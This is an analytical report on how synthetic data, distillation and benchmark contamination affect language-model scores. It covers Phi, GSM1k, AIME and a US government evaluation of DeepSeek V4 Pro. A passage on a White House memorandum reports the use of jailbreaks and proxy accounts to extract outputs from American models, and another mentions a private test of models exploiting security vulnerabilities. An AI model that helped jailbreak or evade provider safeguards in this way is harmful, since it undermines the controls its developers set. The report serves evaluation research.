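The first Phi model, phi-1, wrote Python code. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023), Microsoft had GPT-3.5 write less than a billion tokens of Python textbooks to train it, varying the topics and intended readers to keep the text diverse. For phi-1.5, Microsoft added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense and general knowledge, starting from 20,000 selected topics, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). The only phi-1.5 training data not written by a model was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

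*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes the hypothesis that dense educational text teaches skills such as reasoning with less computation than ordinary web text. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives one reason this might be true. A person may put the final answer at the top of a mathematics solution, before a model reading from left to right can work it out. When a model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it, so a student model can learn the steps in order.

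Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 40% were synthetic text, 15% web pages rewritten by a model, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, papers and similar sources. Microsoft had only 290 billion unique tokens of synthetic text, so it used each one almost 14 times. To build exercises, the company collected questions from websites and had a model answer each one several times. It dropped questions whose answers all agreed, which suggested they were too easy, and questions whose answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, it used the most common answer.

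Abdin and colleagues write that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. They argue that phi-4 went beyond distillation because it outscored its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH (competition problems), 80.4% to 74.6%, and on GPQA, 56.1% to 50.6%.

Microsoft also trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone. It scored 4.9 points higher on MATH than phi-3-medium, an earlier model of about the same size that was also trained on web pages, but 14.8 points lower on the trivia questions of TriviaQA. When web rewrites made up half of the training data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. Since the models were about the same size, this weakness in factual knowledge clearly comes from the training data.

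Microsoft tried to keep test questions out of phi-4's training data with a filter. The filter rejects a text that shares enough seven-word runs with a benchmark question, or a single 13-word run that is not a common phrase. For example, it caught a problem asking how many oarsmen are in a crew whose average weight rises by 1.8 kg when a 71 kg man replaces a 53 kg man. The matching test question gives the number of oarsmen and asks for the new man's weight, so the training text contains the answer. However, the filter compares only wording, and Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased questions can get past it.

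The "Phi-4 Technical Report" also tests phi-4 on 78 questions from the American AMC contests of November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected all the training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models. This is good evidence of real skill, but there is no comparison with an older test of matched difficulty, so the result can't show how far the published scores were inflated.

### A new version of GSM8K

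*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' performance on GSM8K and GSM1k, a matched set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models. Scale AI, the researchers' employer, paid about $180,000 for the set. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took the same number of steps. Other workers then solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. They also dropped some of the rest so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's.

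Several checks suggest that the two sets are alike. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference in difficulty of several percent. A check on models older than GSM8K is weaker still, because GPT-2 solved under 1% of either set. The better evidence is that several mid-range models, such as Llama-2-70B, scored about the same on both.

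The table gives accuracy in percent with the standard prompt, which includes five worked GSM8K examples. The last column gives the fall in accuracy with another prompt, which uses different examples and a different answer format. Falls are calculated from unrounded scores, and a minus sign means the model scored higher on the new problems.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | GSM1k | Fall | Fall, other prompt |
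|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 6B | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 32.4 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 2.7B | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 3.8B | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 14B | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | 2B | 18.5 | 17.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
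| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Yi-6B-Chat's score fell the most of all the models tested. Zhang and colleagues single out the Phi and Mistral families because scores fell for nearly every version. The six Phi models lost an average of 3.8 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the other, but an individual model's result can depend heavily on the prompt. The most extreme example is deepseek-math-7b-rl, which gained 3.1 points on the new problems with one prompt and lost 6.4 with the other. Its GSM8K score was only 18.7% with the standard prompt, compared with 76.0% with the other.

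### Was phi-2's parity false?

On GSM8K, phi-2 scored 1.4 points above Llama-2-70B, a model with over 25 times as many parameters. On the new problems it scored 4.0 points below, so its lead did not reflect greater skill. Most of the skill it showed on GSM8K was real, however. If phi-2 had mainly memorized answers, its score on the new problems should have dropped to the level of other models its size, but it solved 50.4% of them while Gemma 2B solved only 17.0%. Phi-2 can be called equal to Llama-2-70B on the new problems if the stated margin is five points, but not if it is two.

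Phi-2's own fall of 6.3 points is not quite the right measure of the inflation. Any model might lose a point or two on GSM1k if the new problems happened to be slightly harder. The large model sat the same two tests, so subtracting its fall removes whatever part both models share:

$$(\text{old}_{\text{small}}-\text{new}_{\text{small}})-(\text{old}_{\text{large}}-\text{new}_{\text{large}})=6.3-0.8=5.5\text{ points}$$

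With the other prompt, the extra loss is 4.7 points (3.4 + 1.3). If the results are not paired by question, the standard error is about 2.8 points with either prompt, so the extra loss is probably real but could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

The subtraction is reliable only when the two models start from similar scores, as these two do. Suppose a model would get a proportion $p$ of the old questions right without memorization, and has memorized a share $m$ of them. Memorizing helps only with questions it would have missed, so it adds $m(1-p)$ to the score. If $m$ is 10%, a model that would have scored 50% gains five points and one that would have scored 90% gains one. By this formula, phi-2's fall corresponds to memorizing about 13% of the test, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct's fall of 1.4 points corresponds to 14%. The smaller Llama-3 model's fall was 4.8 points larger,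 but that doesn't mean its training data were much more contaminated.

This may be why the strongest models' scores hardly fell in the study. Zhang and colleagues doubted that the developers of these models had simply been more careful about contamination. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and it would be odd for the company to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not the test was in its training data.

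### Looking for memorization directly

A language model usually assigns higher probability to text it trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed, for each model, the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test questions:

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Here $c$ is the number of characters and $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. Models that assigned the test a higher probability tended to have larger score drops on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). This suggests some memorization but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Of all the models, the base version of Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test the lowest probability and the instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts, 2.0 and 2.6 points. The Llemma models were trained on a few GSM8K problems, but their scores hardly fell.

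Math-Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, is the most relevant exception for distillation. Its score fell 7.2 points although it gave the test questions a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this reward model may have leaked the correct reasoning for GSM8K problems even if the problems never appeared in the training data. Tuning a model to the test can also inflate its score without any leak, and synthetic exercises in the style of GSM8K could have inflated Phi's scores this way.

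New questions remain the most dependable check for contamination, but researchers can also reword a test and see whether scores drop. When *MathConstruct* (2025) did this with 12 models, only o1-mini's score dropped noticeably, by 4.0 points with a margin of 3.6, and the drop was no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Detecting contamination from a model's outputs and probabilities works badly for reasoning models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) took a model contaminated with test questions and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Four detection methods then scored between 45% and 54% on average, where guessing scores 50%.

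### The AIME contests of 2024 and 2025

The AIME contest provides free new questions every February. Artificial Analysis scored 19 well-known models on the 2024 and 2025 contests, and according to an analysis of those scores, the models' 2025 scores were on average 14% lower than their 2024 scores. The average drop was 10% for the twelve Western models and 21% for the seven Chinese models, though chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven (p = 0.09).

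The averages are sensitive to small changes in individual scores. GPT-4o fell from 15% to 6%, a difference of fewer than three questions that counts as a 60% loss. Without GPT-4o, the average loss for Western models is 6%. Scores from two other testers show smaller gaps: 16% against 19% in one set, and 10.8% against 11.2% in the other. Some of the models finished training after February 2025 and may have seen the newer questions.

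The 2024 and 2025 contests were about equally hard for people, who did about 4% better in 2025. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) allowed for such differences by matching the scores that the same percentile of human contestants reached each year. Many models still scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than expected from the human results, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40% higher. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent student contest that developers are less likely to train on. These results are the best evidence that AIME 2024 had leaked into training data. The comparison may understate the inflation, because Balunovic and colleagues found eight of the 2025 problems online in similar form, most of them easy.

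A contest can be harder for models without being harder for people. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compared AIME results for every year since 1983 and found that most models did much worse on the 1994 and 2025 contests. The 1994 problems have been public for decades, so novelty can't explain the low scores on that contest. *ThinkBench* (2025) altered the problems and found that models' scores fell little on AIME 2024 and more on older contests. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) found a similar split between older and newer contests when it checked AIME problems against the DAPO training data and another set used for validation. After it removed the overlaps, only 6 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023 remained, but all 60 from 2024 and 2025 did.

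*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examined one model more closely. The model scored 58.5% on the contests from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on AIME 2025. It finished reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem it finished. It also correctly answered 6.6% of the old problems it did not finish, probably from memory. Those answers account for only about 2.5 points of the 21.8-point fall, but memory could have contributed more, because familiarity might also have helped the model finish the old problems.

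Neither size nor distillation explains the drops in score well. The smallest of the seven Chinese models, Qwen3 235B, lost the least, at 2.4%. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, scored 40% on the contests from 1983 to 2024 but only 1% on AIME 2025, while the reasoning models tested alongside it fell by 7% to 30%. A model's country of origin is also a poor indicator of whether it was distilled.

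Comparing models from the same company is more useful. In Artificial Analysis's scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell 9.0 points and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro fell 1.0, a difference of 8.0. OpenAI's o4-mini fell 3.3 points and o3 fell 2.0, a difference of 1.3. With 30 questions a year, the standard error of such a difference is about 9 points even if the two models' results are moderately correlated, so both differences could be due to chance.

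### Small and large models on the same new contests

The 2026 contests are of limited use for comparing small and large models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the 2026 AIME and HMMT, which leaves almost no room to measure a large model's losses. Its main comparison also doesn't include a small and a large model from the same family and generation. The 2025 results from Balunovic and colleagues do include such pairs. AIME and HMMT both took place in February 2025, and HMMT is harder for most models. The last column shows the smaller model's drop in score minus that of the largest model in its family, in percentage points.

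| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Fall | Extra fall of the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | – |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89.2 | 75.0 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.3 | 6.7 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 89.2 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.0 | 74.2 | 10.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.8 | 62.5 | 18.3 | – |
| Qwen3 30B | 70.0 | 50.8 | 19.2 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 41.7 | 28.3 | – |
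| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | −1.6 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 49.2 | 31.7 | 17.5 | −10.8 |

OpenAI's two open-weights gpt-oss models score within a point of each other on AIME but 15 points apart on HMMT, which shows that a near-tie on one benchmark can be misleading. AIME was probably too easy to separate them. However, OpenAI released both models after the contests, so the smaller one may also have gained more from AIME questions in its training data.

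DeepSeek released R1 and its students in January 2025, before either contest, so training on these questions cannot explain their results. The students lost fewer points than R1. As a share of the AIME score, R1 lost 40%, the 32-billion-parameter student 44% and the 14-billion-parameter student 36%. The students scored lower than R1 on both contests, but their scores did not clearly drop more than R1's on the harder new problems.

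## Public and held-out tests in a US government evaluation

New mathematics contests test only one skill. To test others, an evaluator can write its own questions and keep them unpublished. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, did this for part of an evaluation released on 1 May 2026. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek's new open-weights flagship with several American models. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old, but in CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

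CAISI also tested a small model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, because it needed an American model of similar price and ability for a cost comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the most capable model in CAISI's main comparison.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | rewriting a program in another language | 78 | 41 | 44 |
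| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | abstract puzzles | 79 | no result | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71 | 32 | 32 (imputed) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad science problems | 79 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mock mathematics contest | 100 | 90 | 97 |
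| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics contest | 96 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics contest | 99 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI calls the first two tests held-out and uncontaminated. It built PortBench itself and has not published it. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are "semi-private", which means a few outside parties may have seen them. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 result because of technical problems during its run. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated the full score with a statistical model, so the 32% score is weaker evidence than the other figures.

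### A single capability scale

The statistical model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams whose questions differ in difficulty. In the one-parameter version, each language model $i$ has a capability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability of success depends only on the difference between them:

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_i-\delta_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

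A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i-\delta_j}$. When models $a$ and $b$ attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds:

$$\frac{p_{aj}/(1-p_{aj})}{p_{bj}/(1-p_{bj})}=e^{\theta_a-\theta_b}$$

Under this theory, then, the stronger model's odds are the same multiple of the weaker model's on every task, easy or hard.

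CAISI fitted the theory to 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally, and converted capability into points like those of a chess rating. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 and GPT-5.4 mini 749. A lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 has about 17 times the odds of GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, instead multiplies the odds by ten for every 400 points, which makes the same gap about 19 times. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini is within their combined margins of error, which are 28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini.

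### How much the ceiling hides

Odds are useful for studying ceiling effects because differences in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose a large model has five times the odds of a small one. If the small model scores 41%, the large one scores 78%. If the small model scores 93%, the large one scores 98.5%. The same advantage produces a lead of 37 points on the first test and 5.5 on the second. For a small model's score $q$ and an odds ratio $k$, the lead is

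$$\frac{kq}{1-q+kq}-q$$

On the two tests where GPT-5.4 mini did worst, GPT-5.5's odds were about five times as high. The last column of the next table shows the lead GPT-5.5 would have on the other tests if the same ratio held there.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 mini (%) | GPT-5.5's lead (points) | Odds ratio | Lead at a ratio of 5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39 | 5.2 | 38.2 |
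| PortBench | 41 | 37 | 5.1 | 36.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73 | 8 | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 5 | 1.3 | 19.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87 | 9 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 90 | 10 | undefined | 7.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 92 | 7 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 93 | 3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |

GPT-5.5 led by an average of 38 points on the first two tests and 7 on the other six. If its advantage had been fivefold on every test, its average lead on those six would have been 11.5 points. The ceiling on scores therefore accounts for about 26.5 points, or 85%, of the 31-point drop in its lead. On GPQA and the three mathematics contests, it accounts for nearly all of the drop. These scores are not evidence that the small model is close to the large one.

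Even with the ceiling, GPT-5.5 should have led by about 20 points on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, but it led by only 8 and 5. The reference ratio of 5 is uncertain. If GPT-5.4 mini's PortBench score is as imprecise as DeepSeek's, the PortBench results alone are consistent with a ratio from about 3 to 9. PortBench also gives partial credit for each hidden check a program passes, so its ratio doesn't strictly measure how many whole tasks a model solves. But even a ratio of 3 would predict leads of about 16 points on both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience.

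A ceiling can also lie below 100% if a test contains faulty questions that no model can get right. By July the best score CAISI had recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, was 89.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 83.0% on FrontierScience. If the true ceilings were 90% and 85%, a fivefold advantage would predict leads of 13 and 8.5 points. The actual leads are only 5 and 3.5 points smaller, with standard errors of roughly 3 and 4 points, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap. The ceilings could not be much lower than this, given Mythos Preview's scores, and CAISI does not report that either test has so many faulty questions. If faulty questions are not the explanation, GPT-5.4 mini may really be closer to GPT-5.5 at these tasks, or its training may have favored them.

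Odds ratios become unreliable when scores are close to 100%, as they are in the mathematics tests. The SMT ratio of 8.6 depends on rounding. Using GPT-5.5's more precise score of 98.7% lowers it to 6.6, and one standard error either way moves it between 4 and 14. SMT has 58 questions and PUMaC has 55, so a three-point lead on PUMaC amounts to fewer than two questions. GPT-5.5 answered all 30 OTIS-AIME questions correctly, which makes its odds infinite.

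None of the ratios comes near the 17 to 19 on CAISI's overall scale. One reason is that a benchmark total averages over tasks of very different difficulty. If a small model solves 80% of the easy half of a test and 2% of the hard half, its total is 41%. Multiplying its odds of success by 17 on every task raises those scores to 98.6% and 25.8%, and the total to 62.2%. The odds ratio calculated from the two totals is only 2.4. The wider the spread of difficulty within a test, the more the totals understate the stronger model's advantage. This may also have lowered the ratios for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience.

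The same arithmetic applies to a known teacher and student. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists scores for DeepSeek-R1 and the students trained on its outputs. The 7-billion-parameter student trails R1 by 4.5 points on MATH (92.8% against 97.3%) and by 22.4 on GPQA Diamond (49.1% against 71.5%). But R1's odds of a correct answer are 2.8 times the student's on MATH and 2.6 times on GPQA Diamond, so the 100% ceiling on scores can explain the whole difference between the two gaps.

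### Is GPT-5.4 mini a distilled model?

OpenAI has not said that GPT-5.4 mini is distilled. *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes a faster and cheaper relative of GPT-5.4 without mentioning distillation, and in its documentation for the previous generation, OpenAI says only that it trained its small reasoning models through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that the mini models are distilled and infers from their speed that they could have several times fewer parameters than the originals. Distillation is plausible because developers commonly distill their own large models, but CAISI's results for GPT-5.4 mini are evidence about a small model that may or may not be distilled.

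CAISI's comparison also mixes size with generation. GPT-5.5 is newer than GPT-5.4, the larger model that GPT-5.4 mini accompanies. OpenAI's own figures allow a comparison within the generation, and GPT-5.4's odds on GPQA Diamond were 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's, half the ratio for GPT-5.5. Results for the pair vary widely across tests:

- **SWE-bench Pro** (software tasks): 57.7% for GPT-5.4 and 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, an odds ratio of 1.1.
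- **τ²-bench telecom** (customer service): 98.9% and 93.4%, a ratio of 6.4.
- **MRCR v2** (picking out the right one of eight similar items in a text of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens): 86.0% and 47.7%, a ratio of 6.7.

The SWE-bench Pro scores are near the middle of the scale, so the 100% ceiling isn't narrowing the gap between them. The small model comes close to its larger relative, at least on this test of fixing software. The gap between the telecom scores is only two points wider, but in odds it is almost as large as the gap between the long-text scores. How closely the two models match on these benchmarks depends on the skill being tested as well as the ceiling.

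DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't small, but its last training stage was distillation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and work as an agent. It then used these experts as teachers and combined them into one model by on-policy distillation with the reverse KL loss. An allegation that DeepSeek also trained V4 on the outputs of American models became official a week before CAISI published its evaluation.

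### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent US government departments memorandum NSTM-4. In it, he accuses foreign organizations, mainly in China, of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to distill American models on an industrial scale. Asia Times quotes him as writing that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He adds that foreign companies can still use distillation to offer much cheaper products that seem to match the American ones on "select benchmarks".

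The public evidence for the accusation comes mostly from the American companies. The researcher Helen Toner (2026) summarized it for a Senate committee the day before the memorandum. She said Anthropic's report was the most detailed. It described three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory's models.

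The memorandum makes one claim about scores and another about their cause, and CAISI's results support the claim about scores in DeepSeek's case. V4 Pro looks about as good as the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it trails them on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, which guards against choosing tests to make DeepSeek look bad. However, its chart of tests missing from DeepSeek's report exaggerates the contrast by showing only those on which V4 Pro lags, so the table of all nine tests is a better guide.

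Ceilings explain part of DeepSeek's profile, as they do for GPT-5.4 mini, but a ceiling can only shrink a lead, not reverse it. Claude Opus 4.6 beat V4 Pro by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, then scored 5 points below it on the mock AIME and slightly below it on the other two contests. So the two models differ in their mix of skills, or in how well their developers prepared them for particular tests. Scores also depend on the prompt. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the developer's recommended mathematics prompt, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower. A difference of 5 points on one contest is therefore weak evidence of tuning.

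The claim about cause has weaker support. GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same profile as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two are never more than 7 points apart on the eight tests they share, and they differ by 3 points on PortBench. Nobody accuses OpenAI of secretly distilling another company's model to build GPT-5.4 mini. High scores on public tests combined with low scores on PortBench therefore cannot identify a model that copied another. One would expect about the same pattern from any model somewhat weaker than the frontier, because easy tests hide the difference.

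### Public and private benchmarks over time

A separate estimate of the lag uses many models rather than one. It covers 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each score threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, it measures the time between a closed model (one available only through its developer's service) first reaching that score and an open model doing the same. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Based on about 110 such lags, the estimate places open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones by mid-2026. The gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since.

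Measuring the lag in months avoids much of the ceiling problem, because both models have to reach the same score. The difference between public and private tests is therefore better evidence that something besides easy questions makes open models look better on public tests. Contamination and tuning to public tests are the obvious possible causes, but there are others. The lag is largest on the three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests, all of which are private, so privacy and subject matter are partly confounded. Evaluators who want to protect private questions often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes lowers a model's scores. Evaluators also test closed models more often, so those models have more chances to reach a threshold early by luck.

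CAISI removed one of these problems by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the low end of the private range, although seven of the nine tests it used are public.

### Replies to the memorandum

The day after the memorandum, Lebovic (2026) responded with *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, which reports a private test. Each model had to find and exploit, without help, ten security vulnerabilities that his team had discovered but not published. One of them let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM 5.1, which its critics say Z.ai distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, small enough to run on a laptop when compressed, beat Opus in some scenarios.

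If GLM 5.1 really is distilled, this result contradicts the idea that a distilled model can do well only on public tests. Ten scenarios are too few to show that GLM 5.1 is the better model overall, or even that it is better at hacking. Lebovic acknowledges that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than GLM 5.1. His results for the previous generation fit the memorandum well, since the 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model scored well on public benchmarks but did very badly on his test.

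Government testers later reached a compatible result for GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM 5.1. CAISI judged its overall cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same on its narrow cyber tasks. However, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8, although Z.ai said GLM-5.2 approached Opus 4.8 in general coding ability.

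*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain the gap. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set copied from Claude would contain few answers to them. A student model could then match Claude on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write exploits.

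If this theory is correct, it would be a clear case of missing training data. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level filters, so they measured abilities that an outside distiller could hardly have reached. But the theory rests on an unproven accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, and nobody has tested it by adding the missing data. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are both far behind on PortBench, which involves translating a command-line program from one language to another. That is ordinary programming, and there would be no reason for the filters to block it.

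Others doubt that distillation matters much. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the researcher Nathan Lambert looks at the volumes Anthropic reported. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, and Moonshot had 3.4 million. He estimates that these total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model's later training. DeepSeek had about 150,000 exchanges, and he expects their effect on V4 to be negligible. He adds that the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and that text from another model can't replace this.

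The point about volume is weaker than it looks. At Lambert's own rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share comes to 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its students on about 4 billion tokens of R1 outputs, and those students improved a great deal. DeepSeek's share may also have been larger, since Anthropic could count only the use it detected. According to Anthropic, some exchanges targeted reasoning on a wide range of tasks, which could help a model in mathematics or programming. Others had Claude grade answers, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning, or write replies on politically sensitive subjects that would pass censorship.

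Epoch AI guesses that distillation can give a company several times more capability for its computing budget, but not enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, offers another reason why open models can keep up with closed ones on familiar tests but trail on unusual ones. Much of a model's skill now comes from practice environments, which are sets of automatically marked tasks. Leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and laboratories that trail them buy the same ones later at a steep discount. Popular benchmarks are easier to imitate in such environments than unusual ones. Lambert agrees that open models are far behind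 on a few out-of-distribution tests, including ARC-AGI-2, but calls it naive to attribute their standing to overfitting alone, because they also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

### Tests that nobody else can run

Keeping PortBench private protects it from contamination, but it also means that nobody outside CAISI can check whether its tasks are fair, whether its hidden checks reject correct programs, or whether the software that lets a model act as an agent suits some models better than others. In May CAISI promised a full description, but its July report gave only a short paragraph. CAISI is also part of the government that had just accused Chinese developers of distillation.

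CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled but had to send the questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Repeated testing could therefore, in principle, expose a private test to OpenAI and Anthropic but not to DeepSeek. There is no sign that anyone has taken advantage of this, and such exposure could not explain why GPT-5.4 mini, a closed OpenAI model, does so badly on PortBench.

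The main finding for GPT-5.4 mini also holds on a public test, so it doesn't depend on trusting an unpublished one. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of 285 hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University, GPT-5.5's odds of success were 5.2 times GPT-5.4 mini's, almost exactly the ratio on PortBench. The two tests have difficulty in common. The check is less useful for DeepSeek, because its score on the public test is the one CAISI imputed.

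## Reasoning models on altered problems

DeepSeek released six distilled models with R1 in January 2025. They had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and started from existing Qwen and Llama models. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the company fine-tuned them on about 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with worked traces, and the rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek sampled several traces for each reasoning problem and kept only those that reached the right answer. It did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models, either to improve their reasoning or to make them refuse harmful requests.

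The table gives the scores DeepSeek reported, in percent. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 |
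| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 78.3 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 |

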